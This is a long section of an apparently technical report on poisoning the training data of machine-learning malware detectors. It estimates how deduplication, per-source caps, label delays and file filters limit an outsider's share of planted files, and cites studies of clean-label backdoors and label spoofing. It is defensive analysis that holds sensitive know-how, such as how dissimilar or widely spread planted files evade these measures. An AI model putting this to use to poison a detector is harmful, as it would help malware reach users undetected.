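The comparison does not cover goodware, because the team removed known harmless files before matching the two sources. If their goodware also overlaps little, a vendor that combines both sources will dilute what an outsider plants in one of them. For example, if the vendor takes half of its goodware from telemetry and half from VirusTotal, an outsider who can reach only VirusTotal would have to fill 4% of that half to supply 2% of all the goodware.

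### How much one malware family has held

Malware is concentrated in a few families, which are groups of files that share code or behaviour. The largest in van Liebergen and colleagues' data was Berbew, a Windows family with 19.4 million files, or 8% of the 235.7 million files collected and 12% of the Windows programs. The next two, Dinwod and Virlock, had 9.4 million and 7.9 million files, so the three families together made up almost 16% of the collection.

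Berbew's share of all files submitted that year was smaller, probably 4% or 5%. For 11 months the team recorded only files that at least one scanner had flagged, which left out about half of the feed.

Filtering near-duplicates doesn't remove this concentration. Joyce and colleagues filtered them within each week, yet 12 families still made up 34% of EMBER2024's malware, or 550,087 files. These families averaged about 46,000 files each, or 2.8% of the malware. The poisoned files in Severi and colleagues' 1% attack were a smaller share of their class.

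But a family's share of the feed may be far larger than the share that any one person submitted, because it measures how many files one piece of code can generate. Seven of the ten largest Windows families in the feed were worms or viruses, which can produce a new variant each time they spread. Many victims and security companies with no connection to the malware's author may then submit those variants.

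A large number of files also doesn't mean that many people encountered them. The team found only two of those ten families, Vobfus and Virlock, on more than 2,000 of the vendor's customers' devices. Berbew had 19.4 million files but was on fewer than 2,000 devices. Conversely, one unwanted program that bypasses Windows licensing was on two million devices but accounted for only 10,871 files. If a vendor weighted each file by the number of devices that had it, Berbew would have almost no influence on training.

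Concentration also varies over time. In *Learning from Big Malwares*, Song, Huang and colleagues examined 43 million VirusTotal reports from November 2015 and found 11,302 families of Windows malware. They kept a running list of the most recently seen families and checked whether each new malicious file belonged to one of them. When the list held just over 80 families, less than 1% of the total, more than 90% of the files did. A family that accounts for few files over a year can still account for many over a few days, so its share of a training set depends on which days the vendor draws from.

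### Surges from a single origin

An incident from September 2020 gives a better idea of how many files one source can add. Vilaca (2020), in *evilquest revisited*, noticed that VirusTotal was receiving more than 40,000 macOS files of identical size in a day. Vilaca compared 206,091 of them and found the same code in all of them, with differences only in their stored text. The daily counts add up to about 614,000 files over 15 days, with a daily peak of 48,819.

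If VirusTotal's total intake was similar to that of late 2021, this one origin supplied 4% to 5% of all new files on most of those days. Its share of macOS files must have been far higher, since the peak was nearly five times the number of new macOS programs VirusTotal received on the day in 2025 when it counted them. Vilaca concluded that the surge was probably an accident and not a large malware campaign.

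The surge was also more than five times the 7,400 files a day that would make up 2% of the undetected Windows programs. VirusTotal can evidently take in that many files a day from one origin for two weeks, but this doesn't show that an outsider could do the same with useful poison. Only two or three scanners recognised the files as malware at first, but most vendors detected them within days. Their code was identical, so a vendor that removes near-duplicates might have kept very few.

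One publisher can more easily supply a large share of the files when the total is small. By February 2026, VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 add-on packages for OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer. A single account had published 314 of them, or about 10%, and all were malicious. Few vendors would train a Windows detector on such packages, but one publisher could also supply a large share of any other file type that is new or rare.

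### The "VirusTotal poisoning" incident

The best-known report of poisoning on the platform is the rewritten ransomware case that AVID also records. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE classes it as a real incident, dates it to 2020 and names the security company McAfee as the reporter. The person responsible is unknown.

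McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the files had reached a popular file-sharing platform within a short time. The files contained equivalent text, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compilation time. The researchers found that the files were altered versions of one original. Several vendors gave them the same family label, even though most of them would not run.

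From this, MITRE concludes that the files poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The observations support only the narrower conclusion that someone placed manufactured files on the platform and vendors gave them a family label. MITRE doesn't report how many files there were, what share of any training set they filled, or whether any vendor trained on them. It cites no references for the case and doesn't measure any detector before and after the files appeared.

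Even if a vendor trained on the files, they would not have worked for a clean-label backdoor, because they were labeled as ransomware and that attack needs files labeled as benign. They could still have caused false alarms on harmless programs with similar features, or made ransomware families harder to tell apart.

### Goodware by publisher

A defender needs to know how much of the goodware comes from the largest single publisher. Neither van Liebergen and colleagues nor Joyce and colleagues report this, and no other public study appears to have measured it for the files that reach a Windows malware vendor. Researchers group malware by the family names that scanners give it, but goodware has no detections and so no family names.

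A vendor could instead limit the number of files per signing certificate, but only 3.7% of the Windows programs in van Liebergen and colleagues' data carried a signature from which VirusTotal could extract a certificate. Most of the Windows programs in that data had at least one detection, and goodware is probably signed more often. The limit would still not restrict unsigned programs unless the vendor treated all of them as one group or left them out.

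Android requires apps to be signed, and 91% of those in the feed were. But one publisher may use hundreds of certificates, and unrelated publishers may share one, as seen in malicious and unwanted apps on users' phones.

Goodware is probably less concentrated than malware. Malware authors benefit from producing many variants, because each new file may get past signatures that caught the last one. An ordinary publisher has little reason to do this. In AndroZoo, the app with the most versions is a test edition of Google Chrome, and it accounts for less than 0.01% of all files.

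On Windows, though, some legitimate software may also exist as very large numbers of slightly different files, for instance when a publisher generates a separate installer for each customer. This could explain why telemetry finds many harmless files on only one device, but a vast number of small publishers could explain it equally well. The difference matters to a defender, because a new publisher with thousands of similar files would stand out among small publishers, but not if legitimate publishers also produced files in such numbers.

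VirusTotal could answer part of the question itself. Song and colleagues report that in 2015 each report came with an identifier for the submitter and the country of submission. They used the country to show that malware submissions came from 164 countries but were heavily skewed towards a few, with Canada, the United States and China at the top. Counting undetected files by submitter would show how much apparent goodware each account supplies.

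Such a count would have to be interpreted carefully, because the person or company that submits a file often didn't write it. A security company that shares its files through one account may submit the work of thousands of publishers, while one author could use several accounts. Vendors that receive the files second-hand know even less about where they came from. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues point out that people who submit files to VirusTotal don't say how they got them, and that a company with many feeds usually can't find out. A vendor in that position can't directly limit how much of its goodware comes from one source, and has to rely on similarities between the files.

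## How much do deduplication and sampling caps reduce an attacker's share?

Removing near-duplicates can cut 10,000 planted files to a handful if they closely resemble one another, but it removes none if they are all dissimilar. Capping the total sample size leaves an attacker's expected share unchanged unless the vendor caps each source separately. Joyce and colleagues published the rules they used to choose EMBER2024's files, which show how both measures work in practice.

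### What counts as a duplicate

Exact hashing stops a vendor from keeping two copies of the same file. It doesn't merge variants, because changing one byte changes the hash.

EMBER2024 uses TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values. *HAC-T and Fast Search for Similarity in Security* (Oliver, Ali and Hagen, 2020) describes the algorithm. It slides a five-byte window along the file, sorts the three-byte combinations it finds into 128 buckets, and records roughly how full each bucket is relative to the others. A distance of 0 between two TLSH values means the files are probably identical, and larger distances mean they differ more. Joyce and colleagues treated files at a distance of 30 or less as near-duplicates.

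Structural hashing compares how files are built and ignores most of their content. Imphash hashes the list of functions a Windows program imports, and pehash hashes selected header fields. VirusTotal's vhash uses imports, exports, sections and file size, but the company has published few details about it.

These methods merge very different numbers of files. The table gives the number of distinct values in the year of VirusTotal data that van Liebergen and colleagues studied and in a set of labelled Windows malware from *Family Ties* (Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2025). Some files have no value for some of the hashes.

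| Hash | What it covers | 155.5 million Windows files from VirusTotal | 79,993 malware files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (exact) | Every byte | 155.5 million | 79,993 |
| Authentihash (exact) | The program without its signature | 152.9 million | 77,222 |
| TLSH (similarity) | Byte patterns | 134.0 million | 79,236 |
| Pehash (structural) | Selected header fields | – | 31,367 |
| Imphash (structural) | Imported functions | 8.3 million | 20,023 |
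| Vhash (structural) | Several structural properties | 6.4 million | 27,446 |

A vendor would discard about 14% of the VirusTotal files if it kept one Windows file per TLSH value, and about 96% if it kept one per vhash value. The malware set has far fewer files with identical TLSH values, probably because most of it comes from a collection limited to 100 files per family.

Merging files that are merely close in TLSH distance removes more. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped two older malware collections at a distance of 30. The 9,908 Windows files fell into 3,899 groups (61% fewer), and the 24,551 Android apps fell into 17,884 (27% fewer). One family made up 59% of the Windows files, so that collection was unusually repetitive. The grouping method can link two dissimilar files through a third that resembles both, so EMBER2024's rule would probably have kept more files than there were groups.

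Aggressive merging also discards unrelated software. Vitale and colleagues grouped malware by each hash and measured how much the groups mixed different families. TLSH, pehash and vhash were 94% to 97% precise, while imphash was below 90%. Groups often mixed families because unrelated programs came from the same installer, packer or archive tool. Legitimate software uses such tools too, so a vendor that kept one file per structural hash could lose many legitimate programs. Vitale and colleagues tested only malware, and nobody appears to have measured this loss for legitimate software.

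On Android, structural comparison finds many copies that exact hashing misses. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports that about 40% of the apps in two malware datasets had the same map of function calls as another app, often because someone had repackaged the app with a new icon or background. Removing the duplicates lowered detectors' scores by up to 18.5%, because the detectors could no longer recognise test apps from copies in the training data. Vendors therefore have a reason to remove duplicates even if they never consider poisoning.

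### Drawing a week's files

Joyce and colleagues first sorted each week's new files by type and label. They then drew files at random from each group, skipping any file larger than 100 megabytes and any near-duplicate of a file already chosen that week. They stopped drawing from a group when they reached its quota, which was 15,000 files for 32-bit Windows goodware.

Suppose 200,000 goodware files are eligible for those 15,000 places, and an outsider planted 10,000 (5%) of the files. For simplicity, assume that no two genuine files are near-duplicates. The planted files might all differ, or they might form 500 groups of 20 near-duplicates or five groups of 2,000. The table gives the expected number of planted files that enter the training set each week in each case.

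| Planted files | No duplicate removal | Compare while drawing, as in EMBER2024 | Remove duplicates from the whole pool, then draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different files | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 500 groups of 20 | 750 | About 400 | About 39 |
| 5 groups of 2,000 | 750 | 5 | 0.4 |

With 500 groups, EMBER2024's method removes only about half of the outsider's share. The pipeline examines nearly 8% of the pool before it fills the quota. Each group can contribute only one file, but it has 20 files in the pool, and the probability that the pipeline examines at least one of them is 1 − 0.923²⁰, or about 80%. Roughly 400 of the 500 groups therefore contribute a file.

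If the vendor removes duplicates from the whole pool first, each group has only one chance of being sampled. The outsider then places about 39 files, or 0.3% of the goodware. Severi and colleagues' main attack on LightGBM used 2% of the goodware, which would be 300 of these 15,000 places. The outsider's 500 groups would fill more than 300 places under EMBER2024's method, but only about 39 if the vendor removed duplicates first.

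However, cleaning a whole pool takes more computing. Van Liebergen and colleagues needed 22.4 hours to group an average day's 1.4 million files by TLSH distance, and they could not group the busiest day's 2.2 million files within 24 hours. Grouping by vhash took less than an hour on either day. TLSH grouping may have been slow mostly because of the software. They used a Python version of the method, whereas its inventors reported grouping ten million files in 2.2 hours with a faster version.

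Removing duplicates can help an outsider whose files all differ. Suppose the 190,000 genuine files in the example consist of 95,000 pairs of near-duplicates. Removing duplicates before sampling would halve the genuine files but leave all 10,000 planted ones, so the outsider would fill about 1,430 places instead of 750. With EMBER2024's method, the outsider would fill about 780.

In real collections, malware may be duplicated more than goodware. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that removing exact duplicates from an Android dataset eliminated almost half the malware but far less of the goodware. If a vendor doesn't rebalance the classes afterwards, the loss of malware raises the whole-set rate of a clean-label attack but not its class rate.

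### Comparisons that cover one week

EMBER2024's near-duplicate check restarts every week, so a group that keeps producing new files can place one in each of the training set's 52 weeks. Five such groups would contribute 260 files, or 0.03% of the 780,000 goodware files for 32-bit Windows. That is three times the share that Tian and colleagues used against a neural network, but files from only five groups would be much less varied than theirs, so the attack might not work as well.

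The near-duplicate check does little to limit a source that produces many varied files. The 12 largest malware families in EMBER2024 average more than 700 files each a week. A family that was a single group of near-duplicates could have placed only one file, so most of these families must have produced hundreds of files a week that were different enough to pass the check. Harmless files from one author might not vary as much.

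A vendor could compare new files with everything it chose during the past year, but it would wrongly match more of them. Joyce and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a TLSH distance threshold of 30 wrongly matched files 0.00181% of the time. A file drawn near the end of a week's quota would be compared with 15,000 files from the 32-bit goodware alone. If errors were independent, about one unrelated file in four would match something by chance. In practice, the errors are probably concentrated among programs built with the same tools. A year-long comparison would involve 52 times as many files, so the vendor would probably need a stricter threshold, which would let more variants through.

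According to the *VTPipeline* documentation on Docs.rs, EMBER2024's published code reduces the number of near-duplicates, while the dataset itself excluded them entirely. If someone reuses the code to build a new dataset, the outsider in the example could place more than one file per group each week.

### Quotas and per-source caps

A quota with no rule about sources doesn't change an outsider's expected share. An outsider with 5% of the eligible files can expect 750 of 15,000 places, or 150 of 3,000. EMBER2024's quotas are for file types and labels, so its rules wouldn't stop one publisher from supplying most of a week's goodware if its programs differed enough from one another.

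A cap per source does limit the share. If the vendor accepts at most 15 files a week from any one publisher, that publisher can hold no more than 0.1% of the 15,000 places. An outsider who wants a class rate *c* in a quota of *Q* files, with a cap of *m* files per source, must appear as at least

*cQ* / *m*

different sources. For 2% of the goodware, that is 20 sources with a cap of 15, or 300 with a cap of one. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to pose as a new source.

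Caps do little against very small attacks. Tian and colleagues' rate of 0.01% is 1.5 files a week, which one source could supply under a weekly cap of two files per source. Even under a cap of one, an outsider would need only two sources.

The vendor also has to decide what counts as a source:

- **Submitter.** A cap per account would mostly restrict security companies that share many publishers' files, and an outsider could avoid it with several accounts.
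- **Signer.** The signed Windows files in van Liebergen and colleagues' data averaged 34 per certificate, but an outsider could avoid the cap by leaving files unsigned, as most Windows programs in that data are.
- **Publisher.** Company names inside a file are easy to invent, so this works only if someone verifies them, as an app store might.

Caps per signer work better on Android. The signed apps in the same data averaged five per certificate, so a cap of 15 would not affect most publishers, though a publisher with hundreds of certificates could still avoid it.

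A per-source cap also removes genuine files, especially from large publishers, including those that release many versions of legitimate software. The detector may then raise more false alarms on the versions left out of training. The cap can also increase the share of an outsider who stays below it. Suppose large publishers supply 100,000 of the 200,000 eligible files and the cap reduces their contribution to 5,000. If the outsider has spread 10,000 planted files across enough identities to stay below the cap, their share of the pool rises from 5% to 9.5%.

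Instead of a hard cap, a vendor could give each additional file from a source less weight. If *n* files from one source together counted as √*n* files, 10,000 files from one account would count as 100. Spread evenly over 100 accounts, the same files would count as 1,000, and over 10,000 accounts they would count in full. This approach discards no software, but like a cap, it can be evaded by an attacker with enough accounts.

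### What companies disclose

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein advises companies that run abuse-detection systems to make sure that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large fraction of the training data. They could limit how many examples each user contributes or give less weight to a user's additional examples. The advice comes from experience with Gmail, where spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

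Bursztein also writes that when services restrict how often an account or address can act, criminals create fake accounts and use other people's infected computers. Black markets sell both. A cap therefore makes an attacker pay for identities as well as for producing files.

Microsoft has disclosed an attack on the training data of its own malware detector. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) reports that attackers sent artificial traffic to build up a digital certificate's reputation quickly. According to Black Hat's abstract for the talk, the aim was to make the classifier classify certain malware as benign. This is much better evidence of an attempt to poison a vendor's training data than the altered ransomware on VirusTotal, because Microsoft observed the attempt itself and identified its training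 data as the target.

Rules based on reputation or prevalence can exclude rare legitimate software, and this attack shows that they can also be manipulated. A vendor might trust a file more if many devices report it or if its signer has a long record, but attackers can fake the reports. Parikh and colleagues think the attackers guessed which features mattered most, namely time, traffic and the certificate. Microsoft noticed the attack because an unusually large share of traffic from Windows 8 devices remained unclassified. Its team then used additional models, built with other features, to remove the fake traffic from the training data. The talk does not disclose how many files or reports were involved, what share of the training data they made up, or whether any malware went undetected as a result.

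Parikh and colleagues say Microsoft also keeps the proportions of labels in its training data fixed and monitors incoming telemetry for anomalies before training. Fixed proportions stop a flood of harmless files from enlarging the goodware class, but an outsider's files can still displace genuine goodware within it. The talk doesn't mention any limit on files per submitter, signer or publisher. FireEye's reduction of common malware families wouldn't restrict a clean-label attacker, who plants goodware.

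A vendor could also take some of its goodware from a trusted collection. The vendor that worked with van Liebergen and colleagues maintains a curated list of known benign files, but the researchers used it to exclude files from a comparison and do not report whether the vendor trains on it. Training on such a list would reduce an outsider's overall share, but the list probably contains mostly well-known programs. The vendor would still depend on the open stream for rare software, and the outsider's share of those samples would be as large as before.

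Bursztein suggests also using a trusted collection to test each new model, which must correctly classify a fixed set of known good and bad examples before release. This would catch poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor because the test files don't contain the trigger.

### Retraining on the most unusual files

The discussion so far assumes that the vendor draws files at random. Some proposed systems instead pick out new files that look least like the existing training data, have people check them, and retrain on those. This saves labour, because the detector is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar files. But it also lets an outsider with unusual files supply a much larger share of the new training data than of the stream.

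The size of this effect depends on how selective the system is. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulates a vendor that can inspect the 500 most unusual of 6,212 Windows files from one month. If 100 of those files (1.6%) were planted, a random draw of 500 would include about eight. If all 100 ranked among the 500 most unusual, they would make up 20% of the inspected files, more than 12 times their share of the month's files.

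The attacker's share depends just as much on how the vendor uses the batch. In the simulation, the vendor adds it to the old training data and retrains from scratch. The old data contain 17,565 goodware files, so 100 planted files would be about 0.6% of the goodware. If the vendor instead updated the existing model using only the batch, the same 100 files would be 20% of the training data for that update.

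Tian et al. and Utomo et al. found that unusual goodware also tends to make better poison. Transcendent, one of the two selection tools in the simulation, selects files that don't clearly belong to the class the detector assigns them, so it could disproportionately pick the goodware that is most useful to an attacker.

Yang and colleagues assume that every file added during retraining is the attacker's, so their experiment does not measure how much selection raises an outsider's share. It tests what such files do to a small neural network when the attacker knows a tenth of the training data and can change only 17 features of a Windows program. With 100 planted files and the largest permitted trigger, the network missed between 87% and 100% of malware carrying the trigger, depending on the model the attacker used to design the trigger.

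The 100 planted files may have contributed nothing to those figures, because the same triggers got 96% to 100% of the malware past a network that had no planted files in its training data. Poisoning did help on Android, where triggers limited to 50 features got about 72% of malware past the clean network and about 87% past one retrained with 4,000 planted apps. That gain of 15 percentage points is small for so much poison, since the planted apps would make up about 9% of the goodware.

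Planting more files could also reduce the attack's success, as Yang and colleagues sometimes found in the simulation. Malware succeeds there only if the network accepts it and the selection tool doesn't rank it among the files for human inspection. The selection tools used a network that compresses each file into a few numbers. When it had many planted files to tell apart, it moved marked files away from ordinary goodware. In one test on Windows programs, the marked files' average distance from the centre of the goodware doubled as the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. A larger version of the compressing network didn't show this increase on the same data, so a vendor can't rely on this effect.

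Because the batch is small, a vendor could check it more thoroughly than the full stream. If the 100 planted files fell into five groups of near-duplicates, keeping one file per group would cut their share of the batch from 20% to about 1%. If the planted files all differed, deduplication would remove none of them, and reviewers would have to notice something wrong with files that really are harmless. Yang and colleagues assume that reviewers label the files correctly but miss the subtle changes in them.

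## Do label delay and re-scanning keep poisoned files out?

Waiting before labelling a file gives antivirus products time to recognise malware they missed at first, which makes wrong-label attacks harder. It does little against clean-label attacks, because the planted files are harmless and a later scan will normally confirm that.

### How an antivirus vote becomes a label

Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of new files a day by hand, so dataset builders usually count how many antivirus products flag each file. EMBER2024 required five detections for malware and none for goodware, and left out the rest. It counted only unrelated products towards the five. Some companies license another company's scanner or share its data, so one mistake could otherwise count several times.

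The count changes as vendors add signatures, so Joyce and colleagues retrieved VirusTotal's report on each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. The second report may only repeat an old scan, so if an apparently harmless file had no scan from at least 30 days after its first submission, the team requested one.

After the wait, 6,315 files that no product had detected at first were found to be malicious, and the team set them aside as a separate test. Anyone who fixed labels on the first day would have counted them all as goodware.

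### How often labels change

In a year of VirusTotal data, Van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files that went from no detections to four or more. These files made up 0.3% of the new files they collected. They would also make up roughly 0.3% of the apparent goodware, since VirusTotal would receive about 200 million undetected new files a year at its late-2021 volume.

The change took a median of 7 days and a mean of 23.8 days, and 12% of the files changed in less than a day. A one-week wait would therefore have caught about half of the changes. Given that mean, at most about a quarter of the files can have taken 90 days or longer.

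These figures probably understate the problem, because the team had only one report for 82% of all files and could not see whether later scans would have flagged them, or what changed after the year ended.

Scanners may never flag some malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped files by VirusTotal's structural hash and found 190,000 undetected files in groups where scanners had flagged most of the other files. That is about 1% of the undetected files in their data, which cover a single month. A vendor could use the same method to withhold the goodware label from a file that closely resembles known malware, even if no scanner flags it.

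### What wrong labels do to a detector

Košťál and Jureček (2026) report in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* that a small number of wrong labels severely damaged LightGBM malware detectors. They used automated tools to alter malware to evade detection, then added some of it to the detectors' training data. In one collection, an unpoisoned detector missed 26.1% of the altered malware held back for testing. When altered malware labelled as goodware made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%.

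The detector's F1 score on ordinary files, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, stayed at about 0.996 out of 1, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack. However, this collection covered only 17 malware families, and many of its files were similar. An unpoisoned detector trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the team's second, more varied collection. There, the unpoisoned detector already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poisoning could do less additional harm.

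The team also varied the share of added files with wrong labels. In the first collection, the added files generally improved detection of altered malware when at most 10% were mislabeled, but clearly worsened it at 20% or more. In the second collection, they still helped at 20%. Re-scanning may therefore protect a detector without correcting every label. If an outsider plants 1,000 altered malware files and a later scan identifies 950 of them, training on all 1,000 could even improve the vendor's detection of altered malware. A vendor that discards unclear files would lose some of this benefit, because it wouldn't train on files with only a few detections.

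Dolejš and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment with 12,500 files. When mislabelled malware made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Correctly labelled files did no visible harm, though the paper gives no figures for them.

Much of that drop may come from a change in the detector's threshold, the score above which it labels a file as malware. The threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9% of goodware. The detector's ability to rank malware above goodware hardly changed. The mislabelled malware may have looked like false alarms during training, which would have pushed the threshold up. Larger amounts of more heavily altered malware, at 5% to 7% of the training data, did less harm and left detection at about 93%.

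### Keeping malware undetected until the final scan

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves. An outsider would have to get malware past the scanners and keep it undetected until the vendor finalized the label.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues tested whether small changes to a file could do the first part. On average, 13 antivirus products tested one at a time missed 91% of the altered malware. On VirusTotal, however, the average number of detections for 30 altered malware files fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far above EMBER2024's threshold of five. The team thinks an attacker could extend the method to more products, but has not shown that it can bring the number of detections to zero.

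They then simulated a labelling service that labelled a file benign only if all 13 products passed it. They chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and planted up to 100 mislabelled variants of each. Eight kinds of detector then misclassified 92% of the targets on average. The variants for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training data. The 0.06% poisoning rate given in the paper is the rate per target. In a separate test with one piece of ransomware as the only target, poisoning 0.06% of the data fooled all eight detectors.

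Yang and colleagues did not test later re-scans or duplicate removal, both of which would probably weaken the attack. The variants differ only slightly, so a pipeline that removes near-duplicates might keep very few. Delaying the final scan also gives every product more time to recognise the file. If each of 70 products had an independent 5% chance of detecting it by then, the chance that none would is about 3%. Real products often share information, so their verdicts aren't independent, but under a zero-detection rule the outsider's file must still evade all of them.

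### Harmless files with a malware label

An outsider can also try to create the opposite error, where a harmless file is labelled as malware. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small pieces of known malware to harmless Android apps without making the apps behave harmfully, a technique they call label spoofing. VirusTotal's scanners flagged all 160 apps the team submitted, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. Thirteen detections would be enough for a malware label under EMBER2024's rule.

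Waiting might not correct this error, because the scanners are detecting malicious content that is in the file. Lan and colleagues did not test whether it would, and they had VirusTotal delete the apps afterwards.

To measure the effect on detectors, the team simulated the attack on a training set of about 32,900 apps, half of them goodware. The table shows how much malware two detectors caught with false alarms limited to 0.1% of goodware.

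| Mislabelled apps | Share of training set | Neural network | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% | 85% |
| 328 | 1% | 43% | 84% |
| 1,643 | 5% | 15% | 78% |
| 6,575 | 20% | 8% | 72% |

The neural network's results varied by about 13 percentage points between runs at the two lowest rates, so the drop at 1% is uncertain. The decision trees lost much less.

Making detectors flag one chosen app took far fewer files. Five mislabelled variants of TikTok, 0.015% of the training set, made four of five detectors wrongly flag the real app in every run, and the fifth in 80% of runs. These results are for detectors allowed false alarms on 1% of goodware. When the limit was 0.1%, success rates ranged from 0% to 90%. For this test, the team altered the app's feature values and did not build working copies.

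An attack like this can damage a publisher's reputation or make a detector less useful, but it doesn't create a backdoor that lets malware through. Its poisoning rates therefore don't estimate how much poisoned data a backdoor requires.

### Why clean-label files pass

A clean-label attacker doesn't need scanners to keep mislabeling a file. The marked goodware that Severi and colleagues scanned kept its benign label, but they tested only 142 marked files in the sandbox. That is too few to show how often about 70 products would raise a false alarm over several months.

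In a larger test, run as a control for their spoofing experiment, Lan and colleagues submitted 20,284 harmless apps to VirusTotal to check whether repackaging alone would cause detections. No scanner flagged any of them. The apps had no backdoor trigger, and the paper doesn't report later scans, but the result suggests that an outsider can alter large numbers of harmless apps without changing their goodware label.

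False alarms during the label delay would remove some planted files, but this would reduce the attacker's share of the training data only if planted files triggered false alarms more often than ordinary software does. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

The wait could also help if analysts found the trigger before training, because they could then search the stored goodware for it. But a backdoor attack doesn't require any malware containing the trigger to circulate before training, so analysts might have nothing to connect the harmless files to an attack.

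### Filters that examine the files

Labels don't expose clean-label poison, so a vendor has to look for something unusual in the files themselves. Besides the isolation forest, Severi and colleagues tried two other filters on their 6,000 marked files. They used clustering to look for tight groups, and a method called spectral signatures to look for files that stand out along the main direction of variation in the data. The table compares a trigger made of rare values with one that imitates common goodware.

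| Filter | Rare values: marked files removed | Rare values: goodware removed | Imitation: marked files removed | Imitation: goodware removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Clustering | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

Against the imitating trigger, none of the three methods removed a usefully larger fraction of planted files than of genuine ones. Clustering would have raised the planted share of the goodware from 2% to about 2.4%, because it discarded a larger fraction of the genuine files than of the planted ones.

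The imitating trigger was weak in that test, but it was effective when Utomo and colleagues placed it on goodware that resembled malware. On EMBER's 2018 data, the detector then caught only 13% of the malware carrying the trigger, and the isolation forest found none of the planted files in three runs.

Dolejš and colleagues built a filter from three models: one classifies a file by its bytes, one by its text and libraries, and one by its structure. The filter accepts a file only if all three agree on its label. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware while keeping 84.5% of clean data. The structural model alone stopped 94.2% of that malware. If 5% of incoming files were such malware, they would make up about 0.3% of the files the filter accepted.

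The same filter could help a clean-label attacker. If every planted file looked like ordinary goodware and passed, while 15.5% of genuine files failed, the planted share would rise from 5% to 5.9%. The filter might do better against goodware that resembles malware, since its models would be more likely to disagree. Dolejš and colleagues tested only altered malware, so neither outcome is certain.

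Losing 15.5% of clean files is also a problem. At the rate undetected files reached VirusTotal in late 2021, a vendor would have to discard or review about 84,000 files a day. Many of these would probably be unusual but legitimate programs that the detector needs in its training data.

Filters have also worked poorly against wrong labels. Yang and colleagues tried six defences against their mislabelled variants, most of which discarded the 5% of each class that looked most suspicious. The attack's success rate fell from 92% to between 82% and 87%. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that compares each file's label with the labels of the most similar files. It often failed because the planted variants of an app resembled one another and all had the same wrong label. The filter also harmed detectors trained on unpoisoned data. Under its stricter setting, one detector caught 14% of malware instead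 of 67%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Newer defences

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence designed specifically for clean-label attacks. It groups the goodware by its most important features, then scores the groups repeatedly to separate the suspicious ones from those that seem safe to train on. In tests on malware and network traffic, it reduced attack success by up to 90%, even with as much as 5% of the data poisoned. The method doesn't require a trusted set of files, but the vendor must train several models.

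Other defences try to repair a model after training. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested one that makes a neural network forget what it learned and then retrains it on trusted data. On network traffic, a trusted set equal to 1% of the training data was not enough to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%. For a malware detector trained on 60 million files, the vendor would have to verify three million files to reach 5%.

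*PBP* (2024) also proposes further training to remove backdoors from malware detectors. This suits neural networks better than decision trees, because there is no standard way to gradually adjust a finished tree model. A vendor that uses LightGBM would probably have to find the poisoned files and retrain without them.

### What waiting costs

If a vendor waits 90 days to label files, its newest training data are three months old. Detectors lose accuracy as software changes, and the delay adds to that loss. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) addresses the loss with retraining that needs fewer labels.

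EMBER2024 gives a rough idea of how much new malware a detector might miss. Its test set covers the 12 weeks after the training period and contains 303,000 malicious files. Only 2,709 of them, or 0.9%, belong to families absent from the training set with at least ten files in the test set. This count excludes smaller families, files with no family name, and new variants of old families, so the actual effect of a three-month gap is probably larger.

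Waiting also requires storage, because files in VirusTotal's feed stay available for only seven days. At the late-2021 volume, a vendor that kept every undetected new file would have to store about 16 million files for a 30-day wait and 49 million for 90 days. It could reduce this by drawing its sample first and re-scanning only those files. A set the size of EMBER2024 needs only 25,250 goodware files a week.

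A vendor could delay labels only for apparent goodware and train immediately on most of the 41% of new VirusTotal files that had at least four detections on their first scan. It could then retrain every day on new malware and month-old goodware, while signatures and sandboxes help catch threats the model doesn't yet recognise.

This compromise has two weaknesses. The newest files in the training set would all be malware, so the detector might learn to treat signs of recent software, such as a new compiler version, as suspicious and raise false alarms on legitimate updates. Accepting malware labels immediately also leaves no time to investigate whether they were spoofed.

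Some faster pipelines let a model label part of the new data. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* combines such labels with a small number obtained for the most informative files, and reports results comparable to full retraining with up to 90% lower labelling costs. However, malware that evades the model would enter training labelled as goodware, and no later scan would correct the label. Košťál and Jureček designed their experiment to represent this situation, in which another classifier's mistakes become training labels.

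## Can a realistic outsider reach the required rates?

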